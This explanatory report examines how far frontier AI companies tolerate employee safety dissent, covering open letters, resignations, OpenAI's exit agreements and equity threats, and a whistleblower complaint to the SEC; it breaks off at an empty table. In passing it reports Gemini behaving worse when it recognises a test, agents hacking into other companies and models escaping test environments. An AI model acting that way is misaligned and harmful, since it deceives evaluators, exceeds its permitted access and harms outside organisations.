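# Safety dissent inside frontier AI companies: how far it is tolerated, and how far that tolerance can be trusted

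## What is safety dissent, and what would count as tolerating it?

Safety dissent is an employee's objection that the employer's conduct creates unacceptable risk from artificial intelligence. The employee may raise it in a private memo or on television. The employers here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

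Safety dissent overlaps with whistleblowing but is broader. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noting that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

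### What safety staff do, and what they can see

A safety team finds, measures and tries to reduce the risks of its own company's models. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes one such team at Google DeepMind. The team studies whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is legible enough to monitor. It also builds realistic situations in which a model could sabotage its task, and contributes to Google's risk assessments of new models. Anthropic describes its alignment team's job similarly, and has published examples of unintended actions that its Claude models took during tests and in the company's own offices.

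Staff know most about that last category, and outsiders know least. Companies use their models internally, sometimes in versions that comply with any request, and may let them write code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a released product generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, while a model used internally generates none of these. Governments and the public cannot reliably tell which models a company is running, what those models can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on these models' capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

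Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Revised questions and new companies in the sample may explain part of the fall.

Employees also know only part of what happens in their company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a company's safety rules know things that its board, senior managers and staff on other projects do not. A dissenter may know one test in great detail but not know what the security team did about it.

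### The forms dissent takes

Dissent comes in at least eight forms, here in rough order of what each costs the company.

1. An internal memo costs least, because no outsider hears of it. OpenAI's safety framework tells employees that they can report suspected breaches through a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave the framework only 25% for its speak-up culture, because it guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

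2. A general opinion about AI risk accuses nobody in particular, and company leaders often voice the same opinion. One example is the 2026 petition Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, by the count of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

3. Named criticism of the employer is harder to wave away. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and the letter charged AI companies with having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It is a mild specimen, since the letter singled out no company. Nanda was leading a research team there two years later. All four signers who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

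4. Publication of unwelcome research puts evidence behind the criticism. Shah and Farquhar's team published a finding that Google's Gemini model may behave worse when it recognises that it is taking a test. The same team leaves most of its work on safeguards unpublished, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that silence protects security and how much protects the company.

5. Disclosure to an outside evaluator or a regulator hands the facts to someone who can contradict the company. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked into other companies in the summer of 2026, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak served as technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, in the investigation of one incident. That was his job. An employee in the same seat who told METR that the official account left something out would be dissenting.

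6. Disclosure to the press costs the company its control over timing and framing as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

7. Refusal to do the work can cost a launch date. Picture an evaluator who will not sign a test report that she thinks misleading. The power of withheld labour showed in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within five days. That was not safety dissent, but it shows what staff can do when they act together.

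8. Public resignation costs the company a skilled person and gives the critic a story to tell. William Saunders told a US Senate hearing why he had left OpenAI: he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Saunders (2024) used the same testimony to ask for independent oversight.

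The order is only rough, since a leak about a trivial matter may do less damage than a key engineer's refusal. But people tend to take their concerns outside the organisation over time. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers across 15 industries. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. So a company that wants to keep disputes internal has a practical reason to answer memos.

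The order also matters to outsiders judging a company. A company loses little by letting employees hold gloomy views about AI in general, so this permission is weak evidence that it tolerates dissent. How it responds when allowing dissent would mean losing something it wants, such as a launch, a contract or a secret, is stronger evidence.

### Four meanings of tolerance

People who call a company tolerant of dissent may mean that it lets employees speak, doesn't punish those who do, gives them the resources to work on the problem, or acts on their concerns. Strictly, tolerance means not punishing dissenters. The other three are worth having, but a company can provide any one of them without the rest.

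Ines, an invented researcher at an invented company called Halden, tests the software that monitors the company's coding agents for sabotage. She finds that it misses one attempt in five. She posts a memo that all staff can read, asking for two engineers and a six-week delay to the next launch. Later she says on a podcast, under her own name, that Halden is moving too fast. Nobody rebukes her. The chief executive thanks her at a staff meeting, and she gets her usual bonus. The two engineers go to the product team, and Halden launches on the original date with the monitoring software unchanged.

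Halden let Ines speak and did not punish her, but it gave her no resources and, as far as anyone can see, did not act on what she said. Its recruiters could still truthfully say that staff criticise the company in public and keep their jobs.

A company can heed a warning without doing what the dissenter asks. Halden's managers may have read the memo and correctly judged that a second safeguard would catch what the first one missed. A fairer test is whether they answered her argument, and whether a better argument could have changed the date. A company may also heed a warning without tolerating the dissenter, as when it promptly fixes a flaw but dismisses the person who told a reporter about it.

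Outsiders can see some of these things much more easily than others. A podcast is public, and a dismissal usually becomes known, but a stalled promotion or a quiet transfer may not. Outsiders rarely see detailed budgets for staff and computing power, and they almost never see the reasoning behind a launch decision.

### Employment and equity terms

Most American employment is *at will*, meaning that either side may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Every state except Montana presumes this, according to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024) gives the California rule. One exception, which Thomson Reuters counts in 42 states, bars employers from dismissing someone for reasons that violate public policy, such as the employee's refusal to falsify reports.

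*Vesting* means earning stock in instalments over a period of service. Employees own the stock that has vested, but they ordinarily forfeit the rest if they leave early or the company dismisses them.

Shares in a private company have no open market, so holders can't turn even vested equity into cash until the company arranges a *tender offer*, an organised sale to investors. Fortune (2024) reported that in OpenAI's December 2024 sale, each eligible holder could sell up to $10 million of stock, and that current employees had priority over former ones if too many people wanted to sell. Fortune (2025) describes such sales as a way to keep talent.

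OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out US$14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Tender offers will matter less at companies that list on a stock exchange, as Anthropic proposed to do in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. But a lock-up, a period after listing when existing holders may not sell, can still delay their payout. Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

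A *confidentiality agreement* forbids an employee to disclose the company's non-public information. It has ordinary uses, such as guarding trade secrets. The signers of the 2024 letter objected that broad agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on true or public information. OpenAI asked departing staff to agree to such a clause. After press reports in 2024, it said it was removing some of the harsher language.

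### Why the evidence is hard to read

Companies seldom publish their reasons for dismissing someone, and the person dismissed may have signed an agreement not to discuss them. Outsiders then have two conflicting accounts and no records to check them against. For example, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak and two colleagues, dismissed in October 2026, call the stated grounds pretexts, while OpenAI alleges that they mishandled information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) describes the company's allegation as a "breach of trust".

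Companies and dissenters both have something to gain from being believed. A company wants to recruit, sell and avoid regulation. A dissenter may have a reputation to protect, a grievance over a lost job, or a policy to promote. Beri and Baker observe that whistleblowers benefit from reporting unselfish motives, so they checked such accounts against other people's and against the incentives of colleagues who kept quiet. They still found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases. An interest in the outcome is a reason to look for documents and second witnesses, not a reason to dismiss a dissenter's claim or a company's denial. Independent reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too lenient with it.

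Silence is even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell a contented team from a frightened one. Employees may say nothing because the company is handling the risks well. Homewood and colleagues list other reasons staff might hold back, even from an independent reviewer: fear of managers or peers, a belief that nothing will change, attachment to high pay, and worry about breaching a contract. They add that groups may keep quiet together when all the members share in a reward. A rising share price is one such reward.

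Past cases don't show how common retaliation is, either. Beri and Baker found it in 57–67% of their 30 cases, but they drew them from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. The sample leaves out people whose reports failed and people who never reported, and it includes no cases after 2020.

A count of dismissed critics can mislead because it leaves out how many people spoke up and how many stayed quiet out of fear. In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each employ 100 people with serious safety worries. At Alder, five speak up and the company dismisses one, while fear keeps the other 95 quiet. At Birch, 50 speak up and the company dismisses five. Birch dismisses five times as many critics, but a critic at Alder is twice as likely to be dismissed.

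## What do employees say in public today?

Only thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, and eight of the thirteen had already left their companies. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

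The signers asked AI companies for four things:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to touch the vested equity of people who criticise;
- to set up a channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, with anonymity that staff could verify;
- to let current and former staff raise their concerns in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets;
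- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The request about confidential information goes furthest, because it covers secrets as well as opinions. But the signers accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel, staff should try that first.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. A hotline is part of what the signers wanted, but they had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. In the reply Axios reported, OpenAI made no promise to staff who publish confidential information. DeepMind did not immediately respond.

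Platformer found that the charges offered few specifics, and suggested that the agreements the signers were complaining about may have barred them from saying more.

### A thousand signatures

On 28 July 2026 a very different letter came out, signed by 1,134 staff at AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers saw a real risk that this development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted it to be possible to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to do so, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explained.

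The senior signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google.

Most signers gave their names this time. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from launch day, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. At OpenAI, 272 of 330 signers gave their names, whereas none of the four current employees who signed in 2024 did.

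Some of that change may reflect greater tolerance of dissent, but the 2026 letter was also less critical of the companies. The 2024 signers accused AI companies of having reasons to avoid oversight and of silencing the people who could report on them, while the 2026 signers asked the government for help with a problem they blamed on competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed below Amodei was therefore taking little risk.

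The letter's careful wording also allowed people with quite different views to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired how the drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, chose "pacing" over "pause", and left the full scale of the danger unstated. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the threat. He compared the signers to engineers who know that their bridge may collapse and open a joint statement by praising the commutes it could bring. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained about the bosses who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop."

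Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers withheld their names, even though two of the main employers had endorsed the letter. Some may have feared their managers. Others may have worried about future employers or online abuse, or may dislike publicity.

Meta's staff had less backing from their leaders than staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. On launch day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dismissed the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Fifty-one Meta employees publicly took the opposing side under their own names, though Meta's chief scientist did too.

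Seventy of the launch-day signers added public comments, and nearly all of them wrote about the industry, the race or humanity. Swante Scholz of Google was one of the few who wrote about his own employer. "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", he wrote, adding that these dynamics made catastrophe much more likely. His comment is mild, but it comes closer than any other to what the 2024 signers wanted staff to be free to say.

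### Leaving loudly

People who resign have usually been harsher, though not always about their employer. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led research on safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. He planned to study poetry, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*. In the most widely shared line of his resignation letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril", without accusing anyone in particular. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a guest essay in the New York Times. According to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, the essay's title criticised OpenAI for repeating Facebook's mistakes.

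Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that he said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He said many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in Calcalist's fuller quotation.

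According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work at both companies could not withstand competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be deciding such things alone. He did not call the work at either company fake.

Coxon had an unusually good answer to anyone who suspected his motives, because he left Anthropic before any of his stock vested. Staff must stay six months for that, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still held equity in OpenAI, one of the two companies he was attacking.

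In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was well placed to judge the two employers and to make this forecast, but he reported no incident that an investigator could check.

He came closest to disclosing something in a remark about his colleagues. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that executives and senior researchers pick sensible-sounding words for the press and then express fear in private. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but they can see whether other people who were present agree, and within a day several had agreed.

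### Speaking up and staying

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best, "but we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably as people intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to get a plan.

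The admission about the plan was more surprising than the 10% estimate that made the headlines. Such admissions are rarer than such estimates, and this one came from the person whose job is to have a plan. Nolan notes that when the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something about as bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%.

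Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. The marketing theory fits the claim that AI could end humanity, which advertises AI's power. It fits less well with the statement that the company has no plan for controlling AI, which seems unlikely to make investors pay more.

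Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

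Benton's two words deserve some weight because the claims he vouched for included a charge of irresponsibility against his own employer. Hubinger defended Anthropic's efforts, which suggests that he accepted Coxon's picture of the danger but not all of the blame.

Current OpenAI staff have been just as gloomy about the world, but more guarded in what they say about the company. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He said he wasn't sure.

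The comments that OpenAI staff attached to the July letter go further. Leo Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway loop in which AI builds ever better AI. David Clyde, who works on pretraining, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, whose job is preparing for misaligned models, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Such a ban would close most of OpenAI's business. Yet all three wrote about a race that traps everybody, and Gao's complaint that no one will stop alone applies to OpenAI only as it applies to every other company.

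OpenAI would find it hard to object to such views, since a member of its own board holds similar ones. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at the company, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they built before alignment had improved.

### Plenty of opinion, very little disclosure

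Employees' public statements fall into three kinds: general opinions about AI, criticism of their own employer, and disclosures of facts that the public did not have.

| Statement | Speaker's position at the time | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024 | Five current staff (four anonymous), eight former | Criticism of AI companies as a group |
| Daniel Kokotajlo on Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 in Bing, 2024 | Former, OpenAI | Disclosure, which Microsoft denied |
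| Mrinank Sharma's "the world is in peril", 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | General opinion |
| Zoë Hitzig's essay, 2026 | Leaving OpenAI | Criticism of employer |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,100 signers, nearly all current staff | General opinion |
| Swante Scholz's comment, 2026 | Current, Google | Criticism of employer |
| Comments by Gao, Clyde and Carroll, 2026 | Current, OpenAI | General opinion |
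| Aidan Clark's post, 2026 | Current, OpenAI | General opinion |
| Jacob Coxon's thread, 2026 | Leaving Anthropic | Criticism of both his employers |
| Evan Hubinger's post, 2026 | Current, Anthropic | General opinion, plus criticism of employer |
| Samuel Marks's thread, 2026 | Current, Anthropic | General opinion, plus a report of what senior staff believe |

More than a thousand people have said in general terms that AI is dangerous or moving too fast. Far fewer have criticised their own employer, and several of those did so as they were leaving. Disclosures are the rarest, and the only clear one came from a man who had already left OpenAI. It concerned another company's conduct and was based on what some employees believed.

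Some cases are borderline. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is criticising his employer, but he is also telling outsiders the state of work that he runs. Marks, too, is giving outsiders information if his remark about senior colleagues is accurate. Staff also disclose inside details that don't embarrass anyone. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said in his comment on the July letter that AI models do more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments. Anthropic had already announced in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code.

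In these statements, no named current employee reveals a failed test, an overruled objection or a skipped safeguard that the company would rather keep quiet. The developers themselves had announced even the most alarming incident that staff cited: the escape of AI models from their test environments into other companies' systems.

Employees may reveal little because there is little to reveal. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety gives some support to this, at least for his four months there. But confidentiality agreements cover facts and mostly don't restrict opinions, so employees would voice opinions and reveal few facts whether their company was careful or reckless.

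### What became of the speakers

Several of the people who spoke out in 2024 have done well since. Nanda signed the July 2026 letter as a staff research scientist at Google. The letter was also signed by a William Saunders and a Daniel M. Ziegler at Anthropic, presumably the two former OpenAI employees who signed in 2024. Another signatory at Anthropic is Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These cases show that criticising one frontier developer need not end a career at the others, and may even help at Anthropic, though they don't prove that OpenAI would have kept these people.

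Tomek Korbak of OpenAI signed the July letter by name. OpenAI dismissed him in October, and he and the company dispute the reasons. At least 271 of his colleagues also signed by name, so his signature alone is a poor explanation for the dismissal.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry. His thread passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also warns that a claim can spread just because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true, so Coxon's larger audience does not make him more credible than Sharma.

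Politicians responded anyway. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, and the council invited Coxon to testify. He was due to appear on 5 October alongside representatives of the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

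Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an immediate comment on the episode, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), and The Next Web, writing after Hubinger's post, found no corporate response to the resignation. Anthropic's initial silence is consistent with tolerance, but an unhappy company would also stay silent if it preferred not to punish a famous critic while the public was watching.

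### Which company's staff speak most?

The July letter allows a rough comparison between companies, because staff at several of them could sign the same text on the same day. The signatures below come from akrolsmir's launch-day copy. The last column is the number of named signers divided by the company's staff count, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn that day, as quoted by thezvi.

| Company | Signers | Named signers | Share who gave names | Named signers per 1,000 staff |
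|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 405 | 76% | 73 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 272 | 82% | 26 |
| Google | 191 | 124 | 65% | 12 |
| Meta | 62 | 51 | 82% | no staff figure |

Relative to its size, Anthropic had nearly three times as many named signers as OpenAI and six times as many as Google. Google's rate is, if anything, too high, because Trask's staff figure covers only DeepMind, while some of the signers work elsewhere in Google, including one in its cloud business. thezvi noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

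Ranking companies by signatures doesn't rank them by how far they tolerate dissent, though. If people stayed anonymous because they feared their employer, Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, should have had the smallest share of anonymous signers, but OpenAI and Meta both had smaller shares. Meta had only 62 signers, so its share could easily reflect who happened to hear about the letter. The few who dare to sign at an unsympathetic company may also be people who don't mind being named.

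Employees who worry about safety are also not spread evenly across companies. Leike had such worries when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the same seems to be true of Saunders and Ziegler. Each such move leaves OpenAI with one fewer potential critic and Anthropic with one more, even if neither company changes how it treats employees.

Too few named current staff have publicly criticized their employer to support a ranking. Hubinger and Benton stand out at Anthropic, and Scholz at Google. They wrote about race dynamics, the lack of a plan or the general truth of a colleague's account, and none of them opposed a particular launch.

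## How do contracts, equity and publication rules keep people quiet?

Before May 2024, if a researcher left OpenAI and never criticised it, outsiders could not tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The contract containing that promise also forbade mentioning it. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the arrangement on 17 May, and five days later Vox published the key documents from hundreds of leaked pages.

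### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI's separation letter told departing employees with vested equity to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep it. Such a release is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also barred leavers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned.

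Employers often buy a departing employee's silence with severance, which is extra pay that the employee can turn down if they would rather talk. OpenAI instead offered people stock they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Departing employees also had little time to decide. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is not long to find a lawyer and get advice on a complicated contract with millions of dollars at stake, and most people signed.

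After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. In new papers, it warned him that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken his shares, but exclusion could leave him unable to sell them for years.

OpenAI's power to do both things came from the founding documents of the holding company that managed its equity. They let the company decide who could sell in a tender offer. They also let it reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". A current researcher thinking of criticising OpenAI in public therefore had to consider losing stock earned in past years as well as a job.

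### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke to the New York Times about Bing, left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He did not sign, and he estimated that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He explained that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for that ability. Few people would make that trade, even among those with serious worries, so a company that offers it can expect very few of them to speak out.

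Within weeks he used the right. Platformer quotes him telling the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", meaning to AGI. The exit agreement would have barred him for life from saying this. Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Whether Kokotajlo lost the money is less clear. Piper reported that he had to surrender it, but OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The company later extended that promise to people who had not signed. If it kept its word, he kept his stock, but he had to decide whether to sign before he knew about the promise.

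### What the executives knew

Sam Altman apologised on X the day after the first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

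Vox had signature pages showing that Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that imposed silence. Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer.

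Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted. It is harder to believe that the company as a whole didn't know about them. In spring 2024 someone at OpenAI was emailing leavers to press them to sign, and when one resisted, the company made a different threat. The documents don't disprove Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never cancelled any vested equity, but the threat alone was enough to make most people sign.

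### How far OpenAI released them

OpenAI first said only that it would not cancel equity. Piper's sources took this as a change of policy, but when Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." By 22 May the company was promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the old ones. The next day it wrote to former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed that the release covered a majority of them.

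It left out anyone whose agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Senior people are the most likely to have had the bargaining power to get such a promise. They probably also know more than most about how the company makes decisions, so the exception may be important even if it covers few people.

Executives described the change in different ways. In a letter to five US senators at the end of July, Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements, again except for mutual ones, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). A day later, Altman wrote that the company had "voided" them in May, along with its right to cancel former employees' vested equity, Press Herald (2024) reported. Voiding the agreements protects former employees better than a pledge not to enforce them, because the company could later change its mind.

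OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. That reassures someone who joins a rival but not someone who criticises OpenAI. When the senators asked whether the company would give up its power to keep critics out of tender offers, OpenAI didn't answer the question and said instead that it had never cancelled anybody's vested equity.

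OpenAI let former staff take part in its December 2024 share sale, though current staff had priority. That is reasonable evidence against a blanket ban on former staff, but it can't show whether the company ever turned away an individual critic.

### The complaint to the SEC

That summer, OpenAI whistleblowers reported the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which pays rewards to some of the people who report violations. Their letter of 1 July 2024 asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees from raising concerns with regulators. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people and referred to a formal complaint they had already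 filed.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements and details of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how often employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. If employees need their employer's permission to talk to a regulator, the employer learns who is about to report it.

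Grassley wanted answers by 15 August 2024. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI appears to have announced any outcome since then. The SEC can close an inquiry without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence for or against OpenAI.

Even a ruling against OpenAI might have cost it very little. In May 2026 the SEC fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because 148 former staff had signed exit agreements that waived their right to whistleblower rewards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) puts the fine at $1,000 per contract and notes that many earlier penalties for similar violations were much higher. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per worker, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). At Foot Locker's rate, the fine for a thousand illegal agreements would be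 $1 million, less than the average OpenAI worker's stock pay.

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too. In the summer of 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had concluded that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. That was nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, so the scandal there may well have prompted the change.

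McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention having signed them. A commenter who had seen some of the agreements replied that they had clearly forbidden people to mention the clause. McCandlish later said that anyone could now reveal having signed, whatever their agreement said about secrecy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic continued to honour mutual agreements.

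Refusing to sign would have cost much less at Anthropic. Severance is often worth a few weeks' or months' pay, and a departing employee who turned it down kept all their vested stock, whereas Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. But if the commenter was right about the secrecy, outsiders could easily have assumed that a former employee of either company had nothing to say, when that person had in fact promised to keep quiet.

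### What still binds people

Companies seldom publish their standard contracts, so outsiders know the current terms mostly from leaks, disputes and announcements like these.

| Company | Non-disparagement clauses | How staff can sell vested equity, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
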